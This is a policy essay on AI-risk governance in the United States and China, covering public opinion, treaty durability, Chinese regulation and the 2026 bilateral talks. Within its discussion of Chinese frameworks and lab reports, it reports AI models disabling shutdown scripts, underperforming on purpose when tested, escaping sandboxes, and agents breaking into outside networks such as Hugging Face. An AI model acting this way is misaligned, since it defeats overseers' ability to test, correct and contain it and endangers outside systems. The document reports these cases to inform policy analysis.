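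In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults more directly about the trade-off between safety and speed. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Gallup didn't ask what the United States should do if China refused to slow down. Neither the September poll nor the exit poll covered an international agreement, so support for rules in general is much better established than support for a treaty.

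Trump may not believe that AI lost his party votes. When Douthat asked why Republicans had lost, he mainly blamed the war with Iran, petrol prices and dislike of Israel, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*. Public opinion has little effect on a leader who doesn't think voters care about the issue. Campaigners are trying to make public opinion harder to ignore. A new group, Irreplaceable, has started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

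### Whether other governments could rely on an American promise

Even if an American president wanted an agreement, China would have to judge whether the United States would follow through. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, which in the new Senate would require 11 Republicans even if every Democrat were in favour. The Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations after President Wilson had helped to design it. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, which President Clinton had been the first leader to sign.

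The Senate's consent to a treaty doesn't stop a later president from leaving it. President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress without deciding whether he needed the Senate's approval. President George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and President Trump left the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

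Agreements that bypass the Senate are even easier to abandon. Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice. Its AI policy is just as changeable. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to approved Chinese customers, and a year later Congress was preparing to ban sales of the most advanced chips permanently.

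Officials in Beijing could conclude that any American promise on AI might end at the next election. But open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other side can resume racing at the same time. In the version of the Arden and Boral example with no risk of catastrophe, if Arden's next government announces that it is leaving, Boral drops from 4 (joint restraint) to 2 (a joint race), the same as it would have had without an agreement. So Boral gains even from an agreement that lasts only a few years, provided it doesn't fall behind in the meantime. China might fear falling behind if the United States kept building data centres during a pause in training. It would then have reason to ask for limits on new data centres or a long notice period.

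A president can also make an international agreement more durable than a personal promise by having Congress approve it through ordinary legislation, as Congress did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles. In the new Senate, this would usually require four Republican votes, instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. One of the two may even be compulsory, because a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that significantly limits American armaments. Nobody has tested whether frontier AI counts as an armament.

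If Congress also wrote the limits into domestic law, a new president couldn't revoke them alone, the way Trump was able to revoke Biden's order. Such a law would be hard to repeal for the same reasons it would be hard to pass. Congress can also try to restrict a president's power to withdraw from an agreement. In 2023, it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although a president might challenge that law in court.

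Some agreements have lasted with little legal support because both sides benefited. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, their second treaty limiting nuclear missiles, but the Senate never approved it. Both sides broadly kept to its limits until 1986, even though President Reagan had campaigned against the treaty. The United States also went more than three decades without a nuclear test after 1992, even though the Senate voted against a treaty banning such tests.

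But those limits required the United States to give up fairly little. Halting the largest training runs would require it to give up much more, and a president who thought the danger was a hoax would see no benefit in doing so. Mutual interest would do little to make him comply with an agreement. A law might make him comply, if Congress had passed it under an earlier president or could override his veto.

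## How China has responded to AI risk

Chinese companies must register public chatbots with the government, test them and label their output. But most of these rules are meant to control what people read and to protect social order. A rule against chatbots insulting the Communist Party, for example, does not prevent an AI agent from escaping its test environment.

### Recognising the danger

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since September 2024. That month, the national standards committee TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the committee said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The second version, published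 a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then said one aim was to guard against threats to human survival.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Citing industry reports, it describes cases of models disabling their shutdown scripts, deliberately doing worse once they noticed a test, and breaking out of isolation into real outside systems. It calls for prompt measures against risks to human survival and for work on common guidelines for catastrophic risks. It also calls AI development the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who mentions *anquan* risks may mean loss of control over an AI system, foreign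 espionage or American trade restrictions.

China's senior leaders have also spoken about AI risk, though more briefly. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most powerful officials, called for attention to general AI and its risks. Two years later, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech to a conference in Shanghai, Xi asked how people should get along with thinking machines. According to Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), he wanted laws, risk assessments, early warnings and emergency plans, and compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider. Global Times (2026) reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen in November that AI must always remain under human control.

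Officials at every level of China's one-party state treat a leader's phrases as guidance, and ignoring them can harm a career, which makes Xi's statements stronger evidence than a democratic leader's. But they are also weaker evidence in one respect, because no opposition party or free newspaper can point out when nothing follows. Talk of human control also requires little of Beijing and appeals to developing countries whose support it wants. Xi's speeches prove only that China has recognised the danger in words, if they are judged by the same standard as Trump's.

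China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out six main risks from AI in a cybersecurity journal in September. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on Newsweek's reporting, says he put political security first because hostile forces could use foreign models to spread messages that undermine the Communist Party. The other five were attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of sensitive data, limits on technology exports, challenges to social control, and the use of AI in war. None of the six was an AI system escaping human control. A major state-affiliated think tank did consider that risk in a report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the think tank gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

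Chinese officials therefore seem more convinced of the danger than Trump. They accept that AI could escape control, but they expect this to happen late, if at all, and think the state can prevent it with standards and supervision. Evidence that the danger is close would be more likely to persuade them than further argument that it exists.

### What Chinese experts and the public think

Many Chinese experts expect human-level AI later than their American counterparts do. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said in late 2025 that AI would not match people for at least another 20 years (Colville 2026, *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*). The head of Alibaba said that AI would not surpass people for "a very long time". These forecasts may explain why officials see little urgency. They may also be convenient for companies that don't want new rules.

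Other Chinese scientists are more worried. In 2024, Andrew Yao, the only researcher based in China to have won the Turing Award, joined Western colleagues in calling for red lines for AI, such as a ban on copying or improving itself without human approval. In January 2026, Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, that current safety methods would probably not work on superintelligence and that countries should slow the race towards it. As Colville notes, Zeng recommended Xi's own plan for global AI governance as the way to do this. The interview shows that the party allows experts to argue for slowing down, at least in terms the party approves of.

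Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. Some Chinese developers have voiced concern too. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke.

The Chinese public puts less pressure on the government to slow down. In an Ipsos survey published in 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese respondents answered online and were probably more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and people in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), thinks people in China worry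 most about falling behind, because youth unemployment is close to 17% and more than 12 million graduates are entering the job market this year. He also says officials are beginning to discuss jobs lost to AI. Beijing worries more about unrest than about distant dangers, so unemployment may lead it to slow some uses of AI, though probably not the training of new models.

### Building the means to assess it

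In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The association is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It represents its members abroad, while they do most of the technical work. The association therefore gives foreign governments a Chinese partner, but it has no legal power to demand a company's model.

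The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest on catastrophic risk. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, it has written a voluntary framework with Concordia AI that requires developers who adopt it to test models for extreme-risk capabilities before release. The American scheme is also voluntary. According to the same article, Trump ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to design it, and it would give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release.

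AI Safety in China reports that Chinese researchers have also studied how easily AI agents can copy themselves and how to stop malicious users from retraining a model. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could also get past DeepSeek's guardrails on hacking simply by asking again. Researchers say that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around a sandbox (a closed-off testing environment) at the British institute.

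Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but outsiders can rarely check whether the companies keep them. Colville, an analyst who follows Chinese AI for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many laboratories withhold details of their internal tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. The laboratories admit in technical papers that agents have exploited network access and sometimes crashed a company's own systems. None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming anyone outside.

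Chinese companies may have had no worse incidents, but the public might not know if they had. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't require anyone to publish them. Z.ai, another developer, took down a public list of software flaws that its model had found, and now sends such findings to state databases. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, draws a parallel with COVID-19 and says she expects Beijing to keep the details of a major AI incident secret. Chinese officials may therefore know more about the risks of Chinese models than foreigners do. This could make them act sooner, but the secrecy would also make it harder for other countries to learn from a Chinese accident.

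### Binding the developers

In 2023, Chinese regulators slowed the release of new AI models. Companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for chatbots, following the success of ChatGPT, and prepared the first approvals. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, says the approvals were effectively licences at first but have since become more like registration. Companies still have to run a long series of tests and submit the results, and most of that effort concerns political and social content.

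The testing standard lists 31 risks that developers must check, including breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. The list has no entry for help with biological weapons or for an AI that escapes control. Companies must ask a model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions.

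| Measure | Is it binding? | What it mainly covers | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI, August 2023 | Yes | Political content, users' rights | Barely, though regulators can hold up a release |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Yes | AI-made text, pictures and sound that people might take for real | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Yes, but it added no new duties for AI | Support for AI research and safety in general terms | Only by giving later rules a clearer basis |
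| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Partly; it sets duties but is mostly guidance | Agents that act without permission | Yes, in part |
| Rules on human-like services, July 2026 | Yes | AI companions, emotional dependence, children | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | Everything from false answers to human survival | Yes |
| National standard on agent safety, in drafting | It would be | Safety of AI agents | Probably, depending on the text |

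The second and third versions of the framework are the clearest Chinese statements on catastrophic risk, but they are technical documents from a standards committee. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the second version this way, and the third comes from the same body. Companies are not legally required to follow either version. The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in the law's clause on AI. The newsletter also noted that a key standards body's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention the risks of frontier models only briefly.

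The May 2026 policy comes closer to a rule about loss of control. Three government departments told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and wanted users to keep the final decision. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance towards frontier models that get past sandboxes and attack real systems. Regulators have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse told CNA would be the first in the world.

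If China adopts that standard, it will have turned a warning from abroad into a binding rule. For now, neither the Chinese nor the US national government has a binding rule that deals mainly with catastrophic risk from frontier models. China has more binding AI law than the United States, and its regulators already have enough control over releases to add a safety test to the existing tests. Sheehan thinks the regulators are well prepared to do this if they come to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as a threat comparable to forbidden content.

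China has moved more slowly on a broader AI law. Its cabinet included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out of the 2025 plan. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

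### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

A government that regulates AI carefully may still be trying to build superintelligence first. Whether China is doing so is a major point of disagreement, partly because each side tends to describe a different part of Chinese policy.

Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They point out that China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the race for nuclear weapons, and they say it does not talk or behave in public as if it were in such a race. Chan told The New York Times that China is competing in several other areas instead. Its companies want to keep pace with American models while also making models that are cheap to run, and the government wants robots in factories and AI in as many products as possible. The official "AI Plus" policy sets targets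 for spreading AI through industry, health care, education and public services, but none for reaching superintelligence.

People who think China is racing cite four main pieces of evidence. First, Liang Wenfeng has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told a company conference in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. Second, a state-backed national fund for chipmaking raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and a separate state-backed fund of 60 billion yuan for AI followed in 2025. Third, China is working hard to make advanced chips without foreign help. Fourth, its armed forces have written about "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019.

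This evidence shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but much of it would look the same if Beijing cared mostly about applications. A country that wants AI in every factory needs its own chips if a rival can cut off its supply. Armies can use AI to steer drones and sort intelligence reports without superintelligence. The company statements are harder to dismiss, although Alibaba's Wu said two months later that AI would not surpass humans for a very long time. American companies also state aims that their government doesn't fully share.

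The most important official text, the Politburo's 2023 call for attention to "general artificial intelligence", uses a Chinese term that can mean either AGI in the American sense or AI with many uses. Readers who already believe China is racing to build AGI will take the text as confirmation.

Zilan Qian of the research group GovAI argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington often misread Chinese strengths, mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, illustrates the last two mistakes. In September 2026, its model briefly led a ranking of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Colville's *AI Safety & Xi Jinping Thought* cites an outside estimate that Xiaomi trained the model on 6,000 to 8,000 high-end chips, far fewer than some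 larger companies have. The head of Xiaomi's AI team called computing power a "critical bottleneck". Xiaomi plans to spend at least 60 billion yuan on AI over three years, and Alibaba has pledged $53 billion over the same length of time, while the largest American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Chinese engineers are also cautious about their prospects. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave China a 20% chance of overtaking the United States in AI within three to five years, citing a shortage of chips and a risk-averse work culture. Chan puts the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the American ones. That gap is too small to dismiss, and a country that is behind might still want to race, but it would have more difficulty taking the lead.

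The dispute would be easier to settle if people separated three claims. The first is that leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the evidence for this is good. The second is that the Chinese state is directing a project to reach superintelligence first, and the public evidence for this is weak. The third is that China would refuse to slow down even if the United States verifiably did the same, which nobody has tested. Only the third claim, if true, would defeat a proposal for a mutual pause.

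The view that China isn't racing would be much weaker if the government gathered the country's scarce chips into one secret training project, forbade its best laboratories to release their models, or named superintelligence as a target in a national plan. In 2025, newspapers reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, which could be a sign of racing but would also be a sensible precaution against espionage. Rendall and colleagues add that China might start racing in earnest if it came to believe that the United States already was, which is the self-fulfilling pattern that Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

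If Beijing kept steering scarce chips towards hospitals and factories while its frontier companies went short, that would be evidence against the view that it puts catching up with the Americans first. A more telling test may come soon, when China has a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. One of Zhipu AI's founders has predicted that this will happen by the end of 2026, while an American think tank cited by ChinaTalk expects it in February 2027. If regulators delayed such a model until it passed safety tests, they would be giving up speed at the frontier for safety, whereas releasing it at once to catch up would suggest that the race comes first.

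### Why Beijing rejected the call to slow down

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September 2026. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports the response two days later from the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. State newspapers were blunter, with China Daily calling Altman and Musk's support for the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and Global Times describing it as a Cold War playbook.

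Beijing's reaction does not prove that China will reject limits, because Amodei's essay asked for more than a slowdown. According to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that, under this plan, American companies would slow down only if China were kept behind.

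The timing made this reading more likely. A few days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly.

Beijing rejected the proposal but acknowledged the danger. On the day of the first statement, TC260 released its third framework. The next day, Guo told reporters that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Schaefer told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem, an explanation that fits both statements.

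Beijing's objection might also be an excuse. A government that never intended to slow down would find it useful to accuse foreigners of bad faith, and China has not published a plan for limiting the training of frontier models. Its approach is to manage AI while pushing it into every industry. But a government that was behind in AI and willing to stop under certain conditions could sincerely make the same complaint, because it would want something in return. Washington could test which explanation is right by making an offer that meets the objection. For example, it could let China buy more chips for hospitals and factories if both countries accepted limits on their largest training runs and inspections to verify them.

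### Whether Beijing could enforce limits at home

The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles than the American government if it wanted to stop its AI companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the taxi app Didi, and later that month the government barred companies from making a profit from tutoring in school subjects. Chan says that the Communist Party sets the rules and has many ways to put pressure on AI companies, but that the companies don't simply follow orders. The party leaves them room to compete because an earlier attempt at top-down planning of technology, under Mao, failed badly.

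A government can stop a famous company in public more easily than it can detect a secret training run. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year ban on the most powerful models. Under the plan, independent national regulators would license large models and could shut down projects that broke the rules. A critic tested the plan against the incentives of Chinese officials and companies and found that four of its assumptions were too strong.

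Regulators would need independence that China doesn't give them. A regulator in Beijing is likely to change course when national priorities change, and an inspector who catches an important laboratory cheating may be pressured to underreport it. The critic thinks competence and outside checks are more realistic goals than independence, and points to Chinese nuclear power. China's nuclear regulators answer to the government, but international inspectors visit some sites, and the arrangement has generally worked well.

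Local officials may not want to enforce the limits, because they gain from the growth and investment that a laboratory or data centre brings. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local enforcement also failed to prevent the illegal use of CFC-11 in eastern China. A few very large data centres should be easier to watch than thousands of small factories, because the data centres use so much power and the central government already plans where many of them go. Smaller clusters of chips would be harder to find.

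Companies could also look for gaps in the rules. A laboratory might train several models that each stay below the limit on computing power, then combine them into a stronger one. It might buy smuggled, unregistered chips, or give a modest model much more computing power after training, when the limit no longer applies. American companies could do the same, but the critic expects internal controls to be weaker in China's fiercely competitive technology market. Inspectors would have to watch more than the best-known companies, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models and a phone maker able to produce one of the best open-weight models on a few thousand chips.

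The last weakness is that China will have less reason to cooperate once it can make enough of its own chips. It now depends on foreign chips, and an agreement might bring access to them. By the time China can supply itself, the United States may have given away what it had to offer. The critic wants the treaty to include rewards from the start, such as access to monitored chips and a share of the profits from safe AI.

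Chinese regulators could quickly stop a future release of an open-weight model, but they couldn't recall models already published. Anyone can copy such a model and run it abroad, and TC260 acknowledges that users can disable its safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy. Trivium reports that about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. Xi endorsed "open source and openness" in July, and two days later Alibaba announced that its next model would be open, unlike its previous one. ASPI warns that the slogan is broader than it sounds and doesn't oblige companies to publish every model. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could make Beijing reconsider its support for openness.

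China's political system gives it more continuity than the United States has. Xi has led the party since 2012, and in 2018 the legislature removed the term limit on his presidency, so an election would not end a commitment he made. But no court or legislature could hold him to it, and the government can also reverse policy quickly. In December 2022, after nearly three years of strict COVID-19 controls, it abandoned most of them within weeks.

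## What the two governments have agreed, and where other states stand

China might keep a promise on AI longer than the United States would, but the two governments have not agreed to limit what anyone may build. Since 2023 they have agreed only to talk about AI, to warn each other of incidents, and to keep humans involved in some military decisions.

| Meeting | What they agreed | Form | What followed |
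|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Separate statements | No second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries of the meeting | No inspections |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI | A Chinese announcement | Talks in New York on 20 September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements | Details of the channel still open in mid-November |
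| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, and "guardrails" | Remarks by Trump and his treasury secretary | No published text |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology.

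According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like its earlier climate talks with Washington, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither team came from an institution that could evaluate frontier models or had authority over them, and that this was the main reason the channel didn't survive the change of president.

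In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar pledge in 2022, so of the two countries only China was making a new public commitment. Asia Society, writing before the September 2026 summit, called the statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement covers one use of AI and does not limit AI development.

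### Beijing and Washington

The Trump administration at first let the dialogue drop. Someone who had urged the incoming team to continue it recalled that they "didn't seem particularly interested", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In the spring of 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. The resulting alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

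Four days after that visit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. But by July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was preparing to lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted there, expected the first meeting to settle little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

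Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a meeting mostly about trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi arrived in Washington three days later.

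The two governments described the results of that summit separately. The White House statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with another exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same terms, so there is no doubt that both governments made these promises. Their accounts differ on other points:

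- The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's account kept "AI", and a Chinese spokesman said only that Beijing respected the American choice of word, according to ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026).
- China's account included a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*).

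Because the administration applies "super intelligence" to all AI, a treaty meant to ban only superintelligence in the usual sense would need its own definition of the term.

The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Wang said in October that the two countries should discuss rules and standards for the whole world (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Washington could accept a private understanding with Beijing and still oppose any treaty that other states could join.

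Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose agents under test at an American company break into a Chinese hospital network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns that one could be mistaken for the other. The channel would help only if American officials already knew about the break-in and were willing to admit it, and if Beijing believed them.

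### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi hadn't discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He told Fox News that both men wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, which cites Reuters. At the White House on 20 November he promised "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. NPR found no details of what the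 guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Its report is good evidence that Trump announced an agreement on joint guardrails, but there is less evidence that Xi made one. The White House had not published its own summary when CNA reported on the meeting, and in the remarks Global Times relayed, Xi called for coordination without mentioning guardrails.

On the day of the meeting, Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI. His two positions are compatible if he objects only to international bodies and would accept a deal between two presidents, which is roughly the distinction Kratsios made. But he also rejected anything that would "control" the technology, and a guardrail has to control it in some way to be useful. He did sound more open to guardrails than in September, when, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant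 to add any. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC after the trip. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first rule would forbid a warship's guns from firing at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, which some have been able to do since the 1980s. The second would allow that, and perhaps also allow a small group of drones to choose its own targets.

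"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer with four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Lima statement covered far fewer decisions, but it referred to human control and appeared in both governments' written accounts.

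### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries. CNA reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead.

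Trump had put off even tougher limits, according to American media reports that CNA cites, and told reporters he didn't want to insult China just before arriving. After the trip, he said that China should get only "older chips", but added that it would make its own if the United States sold it none. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few.

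The rule limits Chinese companies' compute and leaves American companies free to expand. Chinese officials can therefore take it as evidence that the United States cares more about staying ahead than about shared risks. American officials can reply that the rule gives China a reason to bargain, since the United States could relax it in return for concessions. That argument would be more convincing if the United States had said which concessions it wanted.

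Xi went ahead with the meeting and asked for more coordination on AI safety, though he could have cancelled it or refused to discuss AI. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi's decision to go ahead suggests he places some value on the AI talks. But he also wanted to preserve the truce on tariffs, which runs until 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over chips might have endangered it.

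As of early December, the presidents were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. Stan reports that the United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any agreement there would therefore more likely be between the two presidents than among all twenty members.

### What the talks are worth as evidence

These meetings show that Washington and Beijing will talk about AI dangers. The meetings resumed under a president who had let the previous dialogue lapse, and they continued through a dispute over chips. But there is no evidence in the record that either government is willing to limit development. The incident channel and the planned exchange of testing methods belong to the second of the five levels of response. The military understanding is a limit agreed with another state, but it restricts how armies use AI, not how capable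 AI may become.

A sceptic would say that the two governments give up nothing by talking. Even a government that was certain to race would want a channel for incidents, to prevent an accidental war, so agreeing to set one up doesn't show whether a government is unwilling or conditionally willing to slow down. Talks can also help a government with no intention of slowing down to reassure allies and voters and gain time. China has a record of breaking off contact when relations worsen, which is when a crisis channel is needed most. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in Washington, although analysts it cites thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

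The usual reply is that arms control often began with channels of this kind. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. In 1971, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and eight months later they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. The 1971 agreement is a useful model because it specified which incidents required a warning, and the AI channel so far has not done so.

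This history suggests only that a channel can make a later agreement easier to reach if the governments want one. People remember the channels that came before treaties and forget the ones that led nowhere. Even the successful channels did not stop the arms race, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

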